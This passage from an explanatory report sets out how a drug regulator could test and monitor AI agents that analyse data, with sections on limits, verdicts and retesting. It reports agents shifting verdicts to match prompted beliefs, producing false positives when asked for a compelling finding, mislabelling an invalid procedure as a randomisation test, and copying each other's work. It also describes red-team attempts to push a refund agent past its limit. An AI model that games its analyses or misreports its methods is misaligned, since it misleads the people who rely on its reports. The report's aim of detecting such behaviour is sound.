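| Search | As many statistical models as the agent chose | 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten |
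| Estimate compared | Average of all estimates in a run | The one estimate that the agent chose to report |

In the June study, both agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs with the verdict that immigration reduces support rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex. These changes could easily be chance, but 20 runs per group are too few to rule out a real increase of 30 percentage points for Claude Code.

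In the July study, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who held those beliefs. Agents also split according to their beliefs about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Most of the reports looked sound to reviewers. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, and in a sample of 40, 31 got a pass from most of the human reviewers.

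The July study's logs help explain the difference. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical estimates. The estimates moved apart over the next nine rounds as the agents tried methods that suited their beliefs, and the gap widened further when each agent picked one result to report. The June study didn't require a long search, and averaging all the estimates in a run removes the effect of the final pick. Comparing one belief with no belief would also capture only part of the gap between two opposing beliefs.

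Freedom to choose what to estimate can't fully explain the gap, because Miao and colleagues found a similar one after fixing the quantity in advance. The gap also doesn't seem specific to one model, since it was similar when they replaced Claude Code with Codex, running GPT-5.4, and changed nothing else. But neither study varied the reminders alone or the length of the search alone, so it is unclear how much each matters.

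Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 18 of 20 while its estimates barely changed, so an evaluator who compared only the estimates would have missed the change. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans under this prompt had no rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and at least ten of those runs ended with a supporting verdict.

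### Spread without any prompted belief

Results can vary widely even when nobody asks for a particular answer. For *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (February 2026), Cui and Alexander had six models write code to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. The models could not inspect their results and revise the code.

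The estimates fell into distinct clusters, even at temperature 0, because the instructions left open how to sort records, how to treat missing values and which records to include. Most attempts found no significant link between the number of appointments and the share that were reappointments, but a few could have led a reader to conclude there was one. The researchers recommend several independent runs and models from at least two providers.

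A single analytic choice can account for nearly all the disagreement between analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for an investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the estimates.

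Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports often narrowed it sharply, but largely because the agents copied them. When measuring trading volume, for example, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

Agents can also agree because they share habits. When Gao and Xiao repeated the test with Codex, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, so a test with Codex alone would have shown little disagreement. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line with the same type of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams chose on a similar task. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

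### A procedure for the regulator

These results suggest the following test:

1. Fix the question, the quantity to estimate and the rule that turns an estimate into a yes or no.
2. List the choices that may vary and the options for each. Ask several models for suggestions, then have experts remove the indefensible ones before anyone sees a result.
3. Spread the runs across the remaining options, several wordings of the prompt and models from at least two providers. Use neutral prompts for the main test, and run sceptical and confident prompts as a separate check.
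4. Keep the runs isolated. In Gao and Xiao's early trials, agents found and copied each other's work.
5. Audit the code and log of every run, applying the same standard whatever the conclusion.
6. Report every sound result, the number of rejected runs with the reasons, and the choices that change the answer.

Gao and Xiao built a system that automates much of this and applied it to ten published studies. One agent lists the possible choices, another rejects invalid ones before any results exist, a third runs the analyses and a fourth checks the code. The typical cost was $56 per study.

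The results also show why the second step needs several models. When a model from another company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. For one of the others, the share of analyses supporting the published finding was 10% with the first model and 46% with the second, because the second model never proposed an important control for pre-existing differences.

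### Reading 18 out of 24

Suppose the regulator's experts approve two comparison groups and two ways of handling earlier liver disease. The regulator collects six sound runs for each combination, using different models and prompts. A run supports the claim if liver injury is significantly more common among patients who took the medicine.

| Comparison group | Patients with earlier liver disease | Typical ratio of injury rates | Runs supporting the claim |
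|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | Included | 2.4 | 6 of 6 |
| Untreated patients | Excluded | 1.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Patients on a similar medicine | Included | 1.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Patients on a similar medicine | Excluded | 1.1 | 0 of 6 |

In total, 18 of the 24 analyses (75%) support the claim. This doesn't mean that the claim has a 75% chance of being true.

The share depends on which analyses are on the list. If the experts approved a third comparison group and all 12 of its runs supported the claim, the share would rise to 30 of 36, or 83%, even if the new group came from the same records and had the same weaknesses as the untreated patients.

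The 24 analyses also use the same data, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. If doctors order more tests for patients taking this medicine than for others, they will find more mild injuries in that group, and every ratio will be too high. In one of the studies that Gao and Xiao assessed, 91 of 192 analyses (47%) supported the published finding. But 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the supposed cause had occurred, so something else was probably producing it.

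To turn 18 out of 24 into a probability of harm, the regulator would need to know how often such a result occurs for harmful and harmless medicines. Suppose that, in cases where the answer is known, at least 18 of 24 analyses support the claim for 60% of harmful medicines and 20% of harmless ones. The result then multiplies the odds of harm by three. If one medicine in ten is harmful, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. The regulator therefore shouldn't compare the share of analyses that support the claim, 75%, with its confidence thresholds.

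The table is more informative than the total because it shows that the association disappears only when the regulator compares similar medicines and leaves out people with earlier liver disease. Doctors may prescribe this medicine to patients whose livers are already at risk, or the last comparison may include too few patients to detect an effect. If its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 1.3, a large effect is unlikely, but an interval from 0.5 to 2.4 would leave open both a large decrease and a large increase in risk. The report should therefore include the estimates and their intervals as well as the verdicts.

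### What disagreement can mean

Analyses sometimes disagree because the question is underspecified, and the remedy is to supply the missing detail and run them again. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the middle half of the estimates for trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but no more than 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. The number of shares traded can fall while their total value rises, so one agent could correctly report that volume fell and another that it rose.

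If poor work caused the unusual results, they should change once someone corrects the mistake. Such mistakes can be hard to see in the output. While assessing the ten published studies, Gao and Xiao's code-checking agents found five errors serious enough to stop the process. They also caught an agent that had labelled a shuffling procedure as a randomisation test. The procedure was invalid but would have produced believable numbers.

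Once every run addresses the same question and passes the audit, and experts have no good reason to prefer one method, the remaining disagreement may reflect real uncertainty. More runs would only measure the disagreement more precisely, so the regulator needs new evidence, such as a trial or a second set of records. But if the experts agreed in advance that the comparison in the last row was the most reliable, its six results should carry more weight than the other 18.

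### How selective reporting exploits the spread

Anyone who wants a particular answer can keep running analyses until one produces it. In the regulator's example, a quarter of sound analyses don't support the claim, so a manufacturer that wanted such a result and picked sound analyses at random would need four attempts on average to get one. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, four attempts would cost less than $7.

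An agent can also try many tests within a single run and report a false positive. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54 to 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from one test chosen in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because what they saw in the data also affected which tests they ran.

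The researchers propose rerunning the agent on many random subsamples of the data. They double the p-value if the agent chooses the same analysis at twice its overall rate when the result looks at least as favourable as the original. A p-value of 0.03 then becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and it can't detect whether a person ran the agent several times and kept the best report.

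Another check is to see where a reported result falls among other sound analyses. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 on agents to analyze the immigration question, and 4,392 of the analyses passed review. They compared these with 897 analyses by human teams. If the human results were typical, about 5% would fall in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results, but 13.5% did. That suggests selective reporting, although the human teams may have used sound methods that the agents didn't try.

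Publishing a plan in advance offers less protection than it used to. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run a released model immediately and repeatedly, so the plan may come after the results. It proposes committing to a plan before the next model is available. The regulator can't wait for a new model every time, but it can log every run in a record that staff can't edit. When a manufacturer submits an AI analysis, the regulator can ask for the data and run its own set of analyses.

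## Setting limits for each level of risk and reaching a verdict

The limit on wrong conclusions comes from the same calculation as the confidence threshold. If a share *e* of the conclusions the regulator acts on is wrong, the average gain per conclusion is 1 − (1 + λ)*e*, where λ is the error penalty. The gain falls to zero at the break-even error rate, 1/(1 + λ), which is 50% for decision A, 10% for B and 1% for C. Above that rate, the regulator would do better to defer every file.

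A system that only breaks even does no good on average, so a prudent limit is below the break-even rate. If running and supervising the system costs *k* per conclusion acted on, in units of the gain from a right one, the limit is (1 − *k*)/(1 + λ). If the regulator halves the break-even rates, the limits are 25%, 5% and 0.5%, and a system that meets them brings at least half the gain of a perfect one. The margin also allows for error in λ, since a limit of 5% avoids a loss for any λ up to 19.

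The break-even rate follows from the costs, but setting those costs requires a value judgement. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that engineering alone cannot determine an acceptable failure rate. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in return for being able to travel. They want a public authority to state the rate before anyone tests the system. Deriving the limit from λ still requires a value judgement, but it lets other people see what they would have to dispute.

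### What tightens as the risk rises

| Requirement | A: read first | B: investigate | C: suspend | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate | 50% | 10% | 1% | Costs |
| Limit on wrong conclusions | 25% | 5% | 0.5% | Costs and a chosen margin |
| Statistical certainty | 90% | 95% | 99% | Convention |
| Conditions tested | Ordinary files | Also reversed evidence, repeat runs and each main group of medicines | Also misleading reports, missing documents and unusual classes of medicine | Judgement |
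| Tester | The team that runs the system | A separate department with its own management | An outside body with no stake in the result | Judgement |

The certainty levels are conventional, but the harm each kind of error would do can inform them too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by how far a test result shifts the odds between two possible rates of harm. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean cases halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 divide them by ten. By the same formula, 915 clean cases divide them by a hundred. Suppose the two rates seem equally likely at first, and approving the worse system would do 100 times as much harm as rejecting the better one. Approval is then justified only if the odds of the worse system are below 1 to 100, which requires 915 clean cases.

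If approving the worse system would do only ten times as much harm, 458 cases would be enough. The extra certainty needed when the stakes are ten times higher therefore doubles the number of cases, whereas setting a stricter limit by dividing both error rates by ten would multiply it by ten.

The regulator can't test every combination of conditions, so it should choose those in which an error would do the most harm or seems most likely. For every serious harm, Srivastava proposes testing at least one severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that several safeguards share.

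The tester's independence matters because people who built a system may avoid the tests it would fail, even without meaning to. Srivastava's scale of independence runs from the building team, through a separate team under the same management and an independent department, to an outside party with no commercial interest in the outcome. For serious harms, he doesn't accept evidence from the building team alone. Outsiders probably find more failures, though he lists this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested with his method. Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing that the European Commission also published, staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't seen it.

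### Dividing the error allowance

A wrong conclusion can arise in several ways. A claim that the conclusion depends on may lack support, the conclusion may not follow from the evidence, or the answer may change from run to run. The regulator can give each of these a share of the total allowance and derive a limit for each defect. For decision B, the 5% might be divided as follows:

| Route to a wrong conclusion | Share of the 5% | Chance that the defect makes the conclusion wrong | Limit on the defect |
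|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported decisive claim | 1 point | 1 in 5 | 5% |
| Faulty inference | 2 points | 1 in 5 | 10% |
| Unstable runs | 1 point | 1 in 2 | 2% |
| Anything else, such as misleading reports | 1 point | – | – |

Each limit is the share divided by the chance in the third column. If one in five answers with an unsupported decisive claim reaches a wrong conclusion, 5% of answers can have such a claim before it causes errors in 1% of all answers. The regulator would estimate these chances from its development files. If it can't, the cautious choice is to assume that every defect makes the conclusion wrong, which lowers the limits to 1%, 2% and 1%. The shares are a convention, and a regulator that finds citations easy to fix might give citations a smaller share.

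The shares can be added because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however they are related. Assuming independence would only lower the total from 5% to 4.9%. The assumption is much more dangerous for safeguards. Srivastava gives the example of two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 2% of the time, but if they share a cause, both could fail as much as 10% of the time.

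If the test has an answer key, the regulator should still measure the total error rate directly. Showing that the total is below 5% takes 59 acted-on conclusions without an error, while showing that unstable runs affect fewer than 2% takes 149. The separate limits are useful because they show developers what to repair and because a system can be right for bad reasons. For instance, it may answer from memory on familiar medicines and then fail on a new one.

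Levy and Perl instead divide the allowance by operating condition, which they call risk budgeting. In their example, a car's automatic braking system may fail because of glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. They weight the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, and the weighted sum must stay within the overall limit.

A limit on the regulator's overall error rate could be unfair to small groups. If 10% of the conclusions the regulator acts on concern children's medicines, the system could be wrong on 14% of those and 4% of the rest, and the overall error rate would still be 5%. At 14%, investigating children's medicines would do more harm than good. Each group that the regulator tests separately therefore needs its own limit, at or below the break-even rate.

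### Comparing results with limits

R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, contains a rule for turning test results into verdicts. The evaluator sets the limit before the test. A claim that the system meets the limit then receives one of four statuses:

- *Supported*: the upper confidence bound is at or below the limit. This holds only for the versions, files and conditions in the test.
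- *Refuted*: the evidence shows that the system breaks a requirement.
- *Unresolved*: the evidence is too thin or too poor to decide.
- *Not applicable*: the requirement doesn't apply, for a written reason that others can check.

An unresolved claim never counts as safe. Nobody may approve the system for full use while a claim about a serious harm is unresolved, but they may approve a restricted use if tests have shown that a safeguard outside the AI model prevents that harm.

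Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to make it exceed its refund limit, and every attempt fails. The upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate of such attempts is still 13.7%, above the 10% allowed, so the claim is unresolved. After the developers add a check on the server, an independent team makes 60 attempts, and again none succeed. The upper end falls to 6.0%, so the claim is supported. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of support requests, because there is no evidence from realistic use that it never completes an unauthorised refund. Limiting the pilot to 5% of requests puts fewer customers at risk, but the risk to each one still depends on the server check.

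R-BED also has no overall score, because a good result on one property could hide a failure on another. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted average has this flaw. Suppose one system scores 100% on calibration, grounding and reproducibility but 0% on citations, and another scores 70% on all four. The first has the higher average, 75%, although none of its citations can be trusted. Rabanser and colleagues combine several measures into one reliability score but leave safety out of it for the same reason. An average can still help choose between systems that meet every limit.

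A regulator that tests several properties may need more than 95% certainty for each, because four separate 95% bounds may all hold at once only 80% of the time. Lonkar therefore suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests when all the bounds have to hold together, as they do if the regulator adds them up. This correction isn't needed if the system must meet every limit to be approved, because a system that breaks one limit would have to pass the test for that limit, and at 95% certainty the chance of that is at most 5%.

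Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava says this and lists seven hypotheses for others to check, including whether trained reviewers would assign the same status to the same evidence. Most of the method's ingredients, such as comparing a confidence bound with a limit set in advance, are older and well established. The system of records and rules around them is untested and may prove too laborious. Following all the rules also doesn't make an AI system safe, since the tests can be poor even when the records are complete.

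### The verdict for decisions A, B and C

Suppose the regulator has improved its system again, using development files, and now runs it once on 2,000 final files. The system answers yes with at least 50% confidence on 600 of them, at least 95% on 300 and at least 99% on 120. For decision A, assessors check a random 100 of the 600. Experts establish the correct answer for all 300 files for B and all 120 for C. The regulator also runs the system a second time on the acted-on files for B and C, and prepares 100 more files with the evidence reversed so that the correct answer is no.

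The citation limit for A and the limits for C divide the total allowance in the same proportions as the limits for B do. Each cell below gives the result, the upper bound at the required certainty, and the limit.

| | A: read first | B: investigate | C: suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a yes with confidence of | 50% or more | 95% or more | 99% or more |
| Certainty required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
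| Error-free conclusions needed to meet the first limit | 9 | 59 | 919 |
| Wrong conclusions | 15 of 100; bound 21%; limit 25% | 6 of 300; bound 3.9%; limit 5% | 0 of 120; bound 3.8%; limit 0.5% |
| Answers with an unsupported decisive claim | 12 of 100; bound 17%; limit 25% | 8 of 300; bound 4.8%; limit 5% | 0 of 120; bound 3.8%; limit 0.5% |
| Reversed files that still get a yes the regulator would act on | Not required | 4 of 100; bound 8.9%; limit 10% | 0 of 100; bound 4.5%; limit 1% |
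| Yes answers that become no on a second run | Not required | 1 of 300; bound 1.6%; limit 2% | 0 of 120; bound 3.8%; limit 0.2% |
| **Verdict** | **Pass** | **Pass, with all other files deferred** | **Unproven** |

The system passes for decision A even though about one in seven of its "yes" answers is wrong, because a mistake only changes the order in which assessors read the files.

For decision B, the system meets every limit if the regulator acts only at 95% confidence or more and defers otherwise. If the regulator instead investigated after every yes, the 15 errors in 100 would apply to B as well. Even the lower bound on that error rate is about 9%, so the claim that the system meets the 5% limit would be refuted.

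The drawback is that the regulator acts on only 300 of the 2,000 files, and assessors have to handle the other 1,700. Lonkar treats the reviewers' capacity as a separate requirement. If the assessors can handle only 1,000 files, the system doesn't qualify, and the regulator must not lower the threshold after seeing the errors. It could look for a better threshold on its development files and then repeat the final test on new files.

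For decision C, the system made no mistakes, yet the upper bounds are 4 to 19 times the limits. With only 120 acted-on conclusions, no result could have shown that the error rate is below 0.5%, so the high bounds aren't evidence that the system is bad. The regulator would need 919 acted-on conclusions without an error, and since only 6% of files produce a yes at 99%, it would need about 15,300 files. If it receives 300 files a month, collecting them would take more than four years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

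A test that better separates good systems from bad ones could help. In Kaur's example, a bad system fails the test 90% of the time and a good one fails 10% of the time, so a single pass divides the odds that the system is bad by nine. Ordinary cases would provide as much evidence only after about 4,400 clean results, if a bad system fails 0.1% of them and a good one fails 0.05%. Reversed files or planted false reports might serve as such tests, but the regulator would have to know how often bad systems fail them. These tests also wouldn't directly measure how often the system causes a wrongful suspension.

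Kaur concludes that when harms are too rare to measure, evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. In practice, a yes from the system in decision C should open an investigation, and assessors should decide on the suspension. Lonkar similarly lists four possible outcomes, with full automation last: research only, use with human checks, automation of a few low-risk cases, and full automation. A system that fails one standard may therefore still be useful under another.

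### Whether matching people is enough

A simpler standard would require only that the system do as well as the people it replaces. PIC/S's draft makes this a minimum, so a manufacturer has to know how well its existing process performs. (The draft still excludes language models from critical tasks, though GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing this.) The standard is attractive because the alternative to the system is usually a person who also makes mistakes. It can also work where nobody knows the correct answers.

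*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who normally score each tender, a company's bid for a public contract. Tenders have no correct score, so the researchers measured how inconsistent the two reviewers were. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and GPT-4o. Both rates were below the 5% limit, and the researchers concluded that the system could be adopted safely.

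A sample of 200 tenders is far too small to confirm the 0.2-point difference. If each tender counts as either consistent or inconsistent, and each pair scores a different set, an evaluator would need about 110,000 tenders per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having both pairs score the same tenders, as in the pilot, could reduce this number, but probably not to anywhere near 200.

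The safety case doesn't need to prove that the AI system is better, only that it isn't worse by more than some margin. That takes fewer cases, but the number depends heavily on the margin. If both pairs are really inconsistent 3% of the time, the numbers for 95% certainty and an 80% chance of success are:

| Largest acceptable increase in inconsistency | Tenders needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points (from 3% to 8%) | 144 |
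| 2 points (from 3% to 5%) | 900 |
| 1 point (from 3% to 4%) | 3,600 |

With 200 tenders per group, the test could rule out only an increase of about 4 points, which would more than double the inconsistency.

The fixed limit of 5% is easier to test, but it isn't clear that the result met it. The researchers report with 95% confidence that the rate of inconsistency was below 5%. But if 6 of the 200 tenders were inconsistent, the 95% upper bound would be 5.8%. The reported result could still be correct if the rate averages several scores for each tender. The figure of 2.8% suggests that it does, because 2.8% of 200 isn't a whole number.

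Low inconsistency also doesn't mean the scores are fair. If the AI system has the same bias against small companies as the human reviewer, their scores will match more often.

The standard should include both people's performance and the limit that follows from the costs. Human review is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the review itself, as Lonkar also shows.

Suppose that in decision B, 1% of conclusions are still wrong after review, and a review costs 2% as much as a needless investigation. Review then pays only if the system is wrong more than 3% of the time. The system's measured error rate was 2%, with an upper bound of 3.9%, so acting without review is probably better, but the true error rate could still be above 3%.

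In decision C, the burden of a review is tiny compared with the harm of a wrongful suspension, so a review is worthwhile whenever it leaves fewer errors than the system makes alone. Matching the error rate of the reviewed process is therefore close to a minimum requirement for acting without review, but it isn't enough. If assessors' suspensions are wrong 3% of the time, their error rate is well above the break-even rate of 1%, and a system that matched it would still do more harm than good.

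### When a change requires a retest

The pass for decision B applies only to the system that the regulator tested. The regulator should record everything that could affect a conclusion:

- the dated version of the model
- the system prompt and the wording of the question
- the search tools and document sources
- the method for obtaining a confidence, including any correction
- the thresholds for acting
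- the software that runs the model

Lonkar likewise warns that a model's version number isn't enough, because a change to the prompt or a threshold can alter the outcome too.

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, so Srivastava scales the response to the change. Each piece of evidence lists the parts of the system it depends on, and how strongly. The default responses are:

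| How strongly the evidence depends on the changed part | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still applies. If a retest is due, no new decision may rely on the evidence until someone repeats the test, and an existing approval lasts only until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim becomes unresolved again. A new model would invalidate all four of the regulator's results for decision B. A minor change to the search tool might require a retest of the citations but only a review of the others.

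Srivastava acknowledges that many tiny changes can add up to a large one without ever triggering a retest. The regulator could count the small changes and retest after a fixed number. Since providers don't always explain their updates, it would be safest to treat any unexplained update as major.

Evidence can also go out of date without any reported change, because files may change without anyone reporting it. Srivastava suggests that an approval last at most 90 days where monitoring matters most and a year where it matters least. He offers these periods as illustrations, and no data support them.

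A retest can reuse much of the earlier work. The regulator runs the new version on all 2,000 final files, and experts need to establish the correct answer only for those that newly pass the threshold. If the new version acts on 310 files, including 280 from the earlier test, experts need to check only the other 30. The limits should stay the same, as Levy and Perl also recommend, so that a worse system can't pass against an easier standard. Staff who work on the system must not see which final files it got wrong, or those files would become a development set.

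### Monitoring when the truth arrives late

While it waits to learn which conclusions were right, the regulator can watch for changes in the share of files that pass the threshold, the kinds of files it receives, and how often repeat runs disagree. Lonkar stresses that these changes justify checking more cases but can't establish the error rate.

Regular audits can detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose the regulator acts on 45 files a month, and experts who haven't seen the system's answers assess a random 15 of them, mixed with other files, giving 45 audited conclusions a quarter. If the system's average stated confidence on these is 98%, about one should be wrong. The regulator could set an alarm at four errors a quarter. With a true error rate of 2%, there would be a false alarm in about 1% of quarters. If the error rate had risen to 10%, the alarm would sound in the first quarter about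 two-thirds of the time. A single error is only weak evidence of a rise, since even at a 2% error rate, more than half of these quarterly audits would find at least one.

Final outcomes should replace the experts' judgements as they arrive, but the earliest ones can mislead because investigations of clear-cut cases tend to finish first. Suppose the regulator opened 100 investigations in one quarter. A year later, 60 have finished, and two of those cleared the medicine. The error rate among the finished investigations is 3.3%, but once the other 40 finish, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 42%. The regulator should therefore group conclusions by the date the system reached them, and wait until nearly all the investigations in a group have finished before using their outcomes to judge calibration.

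The regulator also needs to audit some of the files for which the system answered no. An investigation eventually reveals a wrong yes, but no similar check follows a no, so a wrong no could leave a harmful medicine on sale unnoticed.

If an audit or retest shows that the system no longer meets a limit, the regulator should stop acting on its conclusions for that decision. Mukundan and colleagues list further steps for an institution whose evidence no longer supports a claim, including narrowing the use, gathering more evidence and reviewing decisions already made. For decision B, that means reviewing the investigations opened since the last satisfactory audit, because the system's mistakes may be the only reason some of those medicines are under suspicion.
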